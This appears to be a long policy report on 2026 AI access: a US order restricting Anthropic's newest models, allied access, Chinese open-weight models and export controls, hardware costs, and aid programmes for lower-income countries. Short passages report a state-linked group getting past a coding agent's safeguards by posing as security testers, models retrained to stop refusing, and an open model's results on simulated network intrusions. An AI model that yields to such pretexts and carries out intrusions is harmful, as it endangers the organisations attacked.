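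Legion dropped the case after the government restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on it, so BIS can use the same reasoning in another letter. WilmerHale's doubts about the November rule on rented chips come from the same gap in the law.

Even so, a company that receives such a letter has little reason to wait for a court. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, and negotiation brought its models back in under three weeks. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases, through a process set by statute. A court victory would have helped Legion but left the government without a clear way to act against a model that really was too dangerous.

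### Approval before release

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to write a framework for the most capable models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence.

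The government was already influencing releases before the framework was ready. On 26 June, the same day as the Mythos exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release by 8 July.

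In July, CNBC reported that the government had also taken over choosing early users. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's Glasswing list and the partner list for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed the government's approval. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that large companies had read it, while most open-source developers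 had not seen the preview. The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch reported in August that the review does not cover open-weight models.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to practise, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But these reasons don't apply to the rules for early access, which a water company in Osaka needs far more than the test questions. The government could keep the tests classified and still publish who may apply, who decides and how to appeal.

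The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to compulsory approval, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is critical of Trump but accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

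### What allied governments asked for and received

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, they discussed access for "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, argued that safe access was in the interest of both Europe and the United States because they use each other's technology and have connected financial systems (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted wider access to Mythos to protect European infrastructure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

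Allies did not get access that month. Lutnick's first list of trusted partners, issued eleven days after the dinner, contained only American organisations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

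The reversal was most abrupt for the European Union. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days. On 1 July a Commission spokesman looked forward to more talks with Anthropic and said the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Having a second American supplier helped, but the US government has authority over that supplier too. Later that month the Commission published a plan to create structured ways for Europeans to get secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

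The British government got a different kind of access, for testing. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In late July it published a joint study with its American counterpart, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the closed American models ran with their safeguards switched off. The two institutes evidently kept cooperating closely after the order. But the institute's job is to learn what models can do, not to scan the software of British hospitals and power companies.

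ComplexDiscovery lists 14 countries with organisations in the Glasswing expansion, including Japan, France, Germany, India and South Korea. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic promised more than 15. Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could also cover the older Mythos Preview, which these partners were due to receive, although Anthropic described the order as applying to the two new models. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign partners and did not name any that had received it.

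| Who | What they wanted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 governments | A scheme for trusted partners | Talks in June; first list all American |
| European Union | Mythos for cyber defence | Offer lost within days; GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime; more talks in July |
| United Kingdom | Early testing of models | Tested Fable 5's safeguards; joint study with the American institute in July |
| Organisations in Japan, India, France and elsewhere | Mythos through Project Glasswing | Selected in June; partner lists needed US approval by July |
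| United Arab Emirates | A part in setting the rules | No reported commitment |

Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should help design the controls so that they could apply similar standards at home. This is sensible because a shared standard would let the United States rely on its allies to check users whom American officials cannot easily inspect.

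It is still unclear whether the US government allows developers to share their strongest models with foreign governments. Conner lists this among the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open. On 15 November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, including Japan, the United Kingdom and India, announced a declaration on securing AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. The article mentions no promise of access to models, so allies have agreed to help protect technology that they may not be able to use.

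### The security case and what the restrictions cost

The danger from models that can hack is real. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty companies and government bodies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be security testers, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a few of the attacks succeeded. Mythos Preview is much more capable than that agent and found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

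Keeping the list of users short is also justified because every additional organisation is another place where someone can steal a password or bribe an employee. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of such a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Leaked access to a hosted model is less serious than stolen weights, since Anthropic can shut down the account once it notices, but an attacker could do a lot of harm in a week.

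Anthropic agrees with much of this, and itself decided to keep Mythos from the public. The disagreement is about how to choose users. Nationality is a poor test because it excludes a Japanese water company that has passed a security check but does not stop a hacker with a stolen American account. Checking each organisation handles both cases better. Lutnick moved in this direction on 26 June by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees, but he did not yet extend this approach to organisations abroad.

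Restriction also gives defenders only limited time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The joint British and American study suggests that the lead was still substantial in July. The most capable closed models gained full control of a program in about 20 of 41 tests on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, while the best open-weight model, from China, did so in none. The restriction therefore kept a valuable capability from attackers, but its main purpose is to let defenders repair their software first, and defenders outside the United States need that time as much as those inside.

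#### How much allied defenders lost

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. About 50 partners found 10,000 serious flaws in a month, or 200 each. Over 18 days, that is 120 for each partner. Suppose the order delayed 100 foreign organisations by the full 18 days:

100 organisations × 120 flaws = 12,000 flaws found later than they could have been

This figure is probably far too high. The new partners would not all have started on the same day, and some would have found flaws that others had already reported. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is now the slow part, so a few weeks' delay in finding more may have made little difference. For many organisations, simpler measures matter more. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

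A long exclusion would do much more harm. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these partners make software that organisations in other countries rely on, so if a German company cannot check its code, its American customers run the flawed version too. Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

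Poorer countries benefit from Project Glasswing mainly through software repairs, which they can get without access to the models. No African or Latin American country appears on ComplexDiscovery's list, and India is the only lower-income country on it. When a partner such as Microsoft repairs a flaw, a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update gets the same protection as one in New York, at no extra cost. The hospital gains little if it runs old software that no longer receives updates, or if its records system was written by a Kenyan company that has no access to a model that could check it. The US government could help by adding to the approved list some of the companies that write software for banks, hospitals and phone networks in poorer countries.

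#### Foreign customers and trust

Most foreign customers lost access to a better model for less than three weeks and could use an older one in the meantime. Legion, which had built its platform on Fable 5, claimed serious harm to the work of its Canadian staff. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries got no warning and had no contractual remedy. A careful customer will now want a second supplier and software that can switch models quickly. Both are sensible anyway, but they add costs that the smallest buyers will find hardest to afford.

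The larger harm may be to the government's own export plans, because officials selling a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" to foreign ministries now have to explain what happened on 12 June. Froman compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, and he expects some countries to choose their own systems even if those are worse. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the order treated allies as adversaries and so encouraged them to act like adversaries.

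Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a good counterargument in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He says Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but no other country has enough data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. So allies that object still have no better alternative, at least for the most difficult work. The EU's behaviour supports his view, since it kept negotiating for Mythos and, according to Axios, joined Pax Silica in the same weeks.

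This kind of dependence is different from trust and may not last. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that gains if governments look for alternatives, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". They can do this fairly easily for translation or letter-writing, where many models are good enough. It is much harder for cyber defence, where the strongest models are well ahead and an ally without access to them has few good substitutes.

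The US government could avoid much of this harm without giving up its power to act in an emergency. It could publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, apply them to organisations in allied countries, and give existing users a few days' notice unless an attack is under way. A power company in Belgium could then judge its risk of losing access before relying on the model, and would know how to keep that access.

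## China's open-weight models

A government that worries about losing access to an American model can download a Chinese one and keep it. Open weights leave users less dependent on the developer's continued goodwill than any other way of sharing AI, because users have their own copy of the file that makes the model work. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, but in October 2026 their government proposed export controls that could limit which future models foreigners get.

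### What a foreign user can do with the weights

If the Nairobi hospital's dictation software had run on an open model in a Kenyan data centre, the American order of 12 June would not have affected it. The software company could also have fine-tuned the model, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A few thousand corrected letters might have taught it local drug names and the layout that Kenyan hospitals use. A foreign developer has little reason to do that work for one small market.

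Users without a server benefit too, because any cloud company can install the same weights and sell access to them. NVIDIA, for example, offers a trial service for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Companies that host the same model have to compete on price and reliability, and a hospital that is unhappy with one can move to another. Moonshot's own service accepts requests in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, so a customer can switch to it without rewriting much software.

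Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that open weights may come without the training data and with limits on modifying or redistributing the model. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, describes Kimi K3's licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot's page names a separate "Kimi K3 License", so the terms need checking.

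### How widely people use them and how far they trail

In July 2026 Chinese companies supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded. Indian businesses use models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that some American companies have chosen Chinese models to save money.

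Usage figures by region are scarce. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Such estimates miss most private copies, because a model on a company's own server doesn't have to send data back to its developer. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one engineer may download the same file many times and another may serve a million people from a single copy.

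Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when Moonshot released it in July. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 93.5% on graduate-level science questions, between Claude Fable 5 at 92.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, it scored 43.5% without tools, ten points below Fable 5. On a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot acknowledged that Fable 5 triggered fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

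By November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gave Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the difference. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware said the lag could reach nine months. A lag of this size matters much less for writing a referral letter than for cyber defence.

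### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot publishes them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights need ten of them (1,400 ÷ 141 = 9.9). The chips also need working memory for the text that each user sends and the answer in progress. Companies usually sell H200s in servers of eight, which hold 1,128 gigabytes, so K3 needs two servers. Their sixteen chips leave about 850 gigabytes for working memory.

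K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters, 4% of its total, for each word or part of a word it writes. It has many blocks called experts and runs only a few of them each time. This makes it fast for its size, but the next word may need different experts, so the server has to keep all of them loaded.

Sixteen H200 chips cost $400,000 at $25,000 each. Servers, networking and spare parts might bring the total to $600,000. The two machines holding the chips would draw about 20 kilowatts, and their electricity would cost about $26,000 a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Downloading the model's weights takes 31 hours at 100 megabits a second.

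Smaller open models need far less. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H200s to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |
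| DeepSeek's largest | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 3 |
| A small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1, mostly empty |

A university that wants K3 for research can rent the sixteen chips instead of buying them. At $3 an hour per chip, 2,000 hours a year would cost $96,000. If only a few researchers need the model, paying a host for each request would be cheaper still. The university would give up some privacy, but it could still change hosts.

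The health ministry in Malawi needs only a mid-sized open model, not K3. Its 4,000 staff would produce 40,000 documents of about 500 words each day, or 20 million words. At the speed assumed earlier for such a model, 500 words a second per chip, two H100s could write them in under six hours. With a third chip as a spare, the hardware would cost roughly $100,000 to $120,000, compared with $200,000 a year for the hosted service in the earlier example. The ministry would also need speech recognition, a reliable power supply and at least two engineers to keep the system running. Many ministries would find it harder to hire and keep the engineers than to buy the chips.

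### Who decides what to release

Companies seem to have made most release decisions for commercial reasons. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs. Transpacifica takes this as a sign that Alibaba was following company strategy, not government instructions. ByteDance's top models are also closed. If Beijing had been directing releases, these companies would probably have behaved more alike. A start-up with few foreign customers can win them by giving its model away, whereas Alibaba can charge for access through its large cloud business.

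Beijing supports the industry in more general ways. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promises help for open-source communities, and the government has pushed companies to use Huawei's chips. It can also stop a release. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow 2023 rules that put "equal emphasis on development and security" (quoted in Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Officials allowed open releases for years, so they evidently did not consider the risk serious enough to intervene.

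China's AI diplomacy presents openness as a national policy. In 2024 the foreign ministry promised developing countries ten AI training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading that line in isolation, because Xi's next point was about security and control.

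These programmes could make the models more useful, for instance through a course that teaches engineers in Nairobi to run Qwen. But there is no public evidence that Beijing asked a company to publish a model for diplomatic reasons. The government benefits from the goodwill either way, and the companies lose sales.

There is better evidence that Beijing influences what companies hold back. In the weeks before July 2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The News International that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

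In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models after the government proposed its controls. The timing suggests state influence, although Tencent's chief AI scientist also spoke publicly about the danger of misuse. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without weights in the same period, but the proposal can't fully explain this because Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring.

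### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

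Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the tests for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of them:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the threshold that the American AI Diffusion Framework also used.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
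- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3 meets the second test. GLM-5.4 has too few parameters to meet it, though Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that claim is right, the top-ten test would cover such a model. That test would also raise the threshold for controls as the frontier advances, making older or weaker models easier to export.

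| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or requests over the internet | Outside the controls, even for a restricted model |
| Weights already published | Exempt |
| A new flagship that the company wants to publish | May need a licence, possibly an automatic one |
| A Chinese company licenses unpublished flagship weights to a foreign firm | Licence |
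| A Chinese company runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A model trained on China's "core data" | Ban on export |

The most important uncertainty for other countries is how the final rules will treat new open releases. The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain, but a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it. The ministry mentioned "automatic authorization" for open-source technology, which suggests that it intends to let most releases through. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies not to rely on these easier procedures until the final rules confirm them.

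Comments on China's proposed export controls closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. Since 16 October, however, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they license listed technology to foreign users. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this includes model weights.

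DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first two reported to have registered. An account linked to state television announced that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company had replied to Reuters' request for comment. If the announcement is accurate, companies now treat an open release as needing government clearance.

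The draft would not restrict hosted access, the kind that the American order of June 2026 cut off. A Kenyan ministry could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, but a Chinese supplier would need a licence to install it on a server in Nairobi. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, explains that Beijing wants more oversight of the underlying technology than of services. This works against the ministry's interests, because a supplier can withdraw a hosted service much more easily than a model on the ministry's own server.

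### Why old models stay and new ones may not come

Moonshot could remove Kimi K3 from the sites that distribute it, and Beijing could order the company to do so, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could pass them on. A developer still controls every copy of a model it hasn't released, so it can sell the model as a hosted service, delay its release or never release it.

The American government can also delay Chinese models. The BIS rule of November 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, and Moonshot prefers to train on rented foreign chips. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost this access completely, according to The Business Times. They expect Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next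 flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the launch may be delayed until 2027.

American developers are also slowing their Chinese rivals by blocking distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If Anthropic is right, some of the ability that foreign users get for free in Chinese models came from American ones, and American developers paid for part of its development.

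Analysts disagree less about whether US curbs would slow Chinese models than about when. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on computing power would do more harm to the next generation. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. Countries that rely on Chinese open models therefore have a stake in the US rule on overseas computing, even though it was not written with them in mind.

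A model also becomes less useful as it ages. Kimi K3 will still write letters in 2030, but it won't know about medicines approved after its training unless somebody supplies the information. Engineers will also have to repair flaws in the software that runs it. A ministry that wants to use a model for years should budget for this maintenance, as it would for any other ageing system.

### Misuse, censorship and dependence

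The security objection to open weights is serious because misuse can harm people who never chose to use the models. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic can close a hacker's account, but DeepSeek can do nothing about a copy on the hacker's own computer. A skilled user can also often train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

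Kimi K3 is a more capable tool for cyberattacks than earlier open models. In the joint British and American assessment described by Woodward and Rogoyski, testers gave it a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

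Defenders of open release can reply that the lag gives Project Glasswing's partners time to fix flaws before an equally capable open model appears. Developers can also leave hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this is a good compromise but can't remove the risk entirely.

The security case for withholding weights is strong for the few models best at hacking but weak for the mid-sized models that most hospitals and schools would use. The Chinese draft roughly follows this distinction by focusing on the largest and most capable systems. Its parameter test is crude, since it would also cover a very large model with little hacking ability.

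Censorship is another drawback. China's rules require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and models made for that market often avoid or slant answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square killings. This would not affect a doctor dictating a letter, but it could affect history lessons, where a teacher might notice the problem and pupils might not. Because the weights are open, other developers can retrain the models. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. A ministry without engineers would need somebody else to do this, and would then have to trust the new developer's choices instead of the original developer's.

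Running a model locally also answers the common worry that the Chinese state could read the data, as long as the server doesn't send it elsewhere. The model itself could still have faults or hidden behaviour. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, so a hospital should not let it change patient records without a person checking.

Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing has made many foreign users dependent on cheap open models and is now showing that it can cut off the supply. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might cut it off if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

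American politics could also interrupt the supply of Chinese models. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the growing use of these models abroad has raised concern in Washington. If a ban covered American cloud companies, foreign customers who use Kimi K3 through one of them might have to find another host.

Depending on a Chinese open-weight model is still less risky than depending on a hosted American one, because a user who is cut off loses future improvements but keeps the service. A hospital that uses a Chinese model to write letters, for example, could continue to do so even if no newer version were released. A ministry can reduce the dependence further by keeping its own copy of the weights, choosing a model small enough to run on hardware it can afford, and testing a second model from another country every year, such as one from Mistral in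 France or from an American company that publishes its weights.

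## Public programmes that pay for AI use in lower-income countries

A health ministry that uses a free AI model still has to pay for computers, internet connections and engineers. Foreign aid could cover some of these costs. The American government has announced several programmes to do this since 2024, but there is little evidence that much of the money has reached anyone.

### The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI

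Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, launched the partnership in New York on 23 September 2024 with eight companies. Together they promised more than $100 million to help developing countries with computing power and model access, training, and local data. The State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) sets out the pledges:

| Partner | Pledge |
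|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million, if funds were available, partly for computing credits |
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to Claude for government projects |
| OpenAI | A first $1 million in credits for developers and organisations |
| Google | $10 million, from a larger philanthropic programme |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028 |
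| Meta | More than $10 million over two years, mostly to promote its open models |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over two years in data centres, connectivity and training |

These come to $97 million, excluding Microsoft's and counting one year of Nvidia's training. Nearly half of that is IBM's contribution, which extended an existing pledge on environmental problems. Microsoft's $12 billion was mostly investment that the company presumably expected to earn back. The free cloud services and model access from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI came to only $12 million.

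The State Department planned to spend another $23 million, more than half of it on using AI to support democracy, human rights and justice. This brought its own pledges to $33 million, most of which would not have paid for AI in clinics or schools.

In January 2025 the State Department invited expressions of interest in the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI), due by 31 January. Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, thought that the call probably concerned Anthropic's credits and that each project would need a leader connected to a government. Turkey's higher education council (YÖK) passed the invitation on to universities in a notice, *Project proposal for the "Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)" initiative*, which mentioned the department's $10 million.

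President Trump took office eleven days before the call's deadline and ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid that day. A stop-work order then froze payments even for work already under way, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025). There seems to be no public record of anyone receiving money or credits through the call.

The administration also removed many of the people who might have run such a programme. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency (Bloomberg Law, *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down*). That July the State Department dismissed staff from its cyber and digital bureau. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) first describes the partnership's status as unclear and later calls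 it "inoperational".

Some of the companies' work continued without the government. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* reports that its internet projects have reached 117 million people in Africa, more than the 100 million it had promised. That is the company's own figure, and it may include people who are within reach of a network but cannot afford a connection. Okolo, citing the news site Semafor, wrote in January 2026 that construction had not begun on Microsoft's planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, which was supposed to open that May.

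### The Tech Corps and the India summit

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said developing countries face two extra barriers, a shortage of finance and a shortage of the technical skill to use AI well (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He urged these countries to start with services such as health care, education and agriculture (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

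He announced AI programmes at the export lenders, a new World Bank fund, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that makes grants to poorer countries. He gave no amounts. Grants would matter most to a country like Malawi, which may not be able to borrow.

On skills, he announced the US Tech Prosperity Corps, usually called the Tech Corps. It will send volunteers through the Peace Corps, the American agency that places volunteers abroad. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the Tech Corps would send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years, starting with 500, and that companies and charities would pay part of the cost (Lowenkron and Eastland, *Trump plans 'Tech Corps' to promote AI abroad, gain edge over China*).

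These numbers are ambitious. The whole Peace Corps has 3,400 volunteers and trainees and a budget of $410.5 million, or about $121,000 per person, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*. At that average, 500 Tech Corps volunteers would cost about $60 million a year, yet Congress had cut the agency's funding by $20 million just before the launch, the National Peace Corps Association (2026) reported.

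The Peace Corps' *American Technology to Power Prosperity* describes a project much like the Nairobi hospital's, in which a country buys a system that turns patient visits into clinical notes. Volunteers connect it to a hospital's routines, train staff, help write privacy rules and adapt it to the local language. Most volunteers would stay for 12 to 27 months, long enough to notice if staff stop using the software. They need a science or technical degree or similar experience, but it doesn't have to be in computer science, so a hospital would still want an engineer for the harder parts.

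The Peace Corps will send volunteers only to countries that already host it, buy AI through the American AI Exports Program and ask for help. A ministry that installed a Chinese or French open model on its own server would get no volunteers.

The condition also delays the start. The Peace Corps hoped to have volunteers in place by autumn 2026, but the Commerce Department chose the first export packages only in November. Volunteers also train for three months first. The Tech Corps is therefore unlikely to help a hospital until well into 2027.

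The State Department has its own smaller grant programme, *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)*. It offered one American organisation $4 million over three years to help foreign governments write AI strategies, loosen regulation and train officials, partly by giving them cloud credits. The department gave preference to applicants with experience in Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands.

By contrast, the State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* offered about $50 million, over twelve times as much, for a system to track AI-related goods through customs, beginning in Panama. None of its 21 priority countries and economies is in sub-Saharan Africa. The system may help customs officials, but its main purpose is to secure supply chains for the United States and its partners.

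### British and United Nations plans

In November 2023, the United Kingdom put £38 million into AI for Development, an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others. The programme focuses mainly on Africa. It supports university AI laboratories and work on African languages, and helps governments write rules. Okolo contrasts the multi-year commitments of British, Canadian, Swedish and German aid agencies with the interruptions in Washington.

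British aid is easier to trust than American aid because Britain has less AI to sell. A researcher in Ghana can use the money to improve an American, Chinese or local model. But laboratories take years to produce anything that a patient or pupil would notice, and Britain is cutting its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

The largest and least certain plan is a voluntary Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. A 2025 UN report suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. At the India summit, Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. That $3 billion would be about 90 times the State Department's 2024 pledge.

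The fund was still a proposal when he spoke. The United States looks unlikely to contribute, since Kratsios told the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI and complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in UN forums. China may be more willing, since it sponsored a 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building that more than 140 countries co-sponsored.

### What a host can buy and what it can require

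These programmes use five main instruments, and each leaves the recipient with something different when the money stops.

| Instrument | What is left when the money stops | Whose consent the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or model credits | Software that needs a new source of payment | The company giving them |
| Bulk purchase of model access | The same, perhaps with a fixed price | The seller, who is being paid |
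| Grants for local-language data | Recordings and text that work with any model | The people recorded and the grantee |
| Training | Skills, unless the trainees leave | Trainers and the recipient government |
| Public computing centres | Machines that last about five years | The chip seller and the host country |

Credits are cheap for a company to give because it pays only for running its servers. At the two cents a document assumed earlier for Malawi, Anthropic's $1 million in credits would pay for 50 million letters and notes, or five years' work for the ministry's 4,000 staff. However, credits can't pay for laptops or router repairs.

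Buying in bulk gives the buyer more control. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply AI to the American government for a limited period at a nominal price of $1. The State Department could ask for a similar discount for foreign clinics and schools, and specify in the contract the price after the discount ends.

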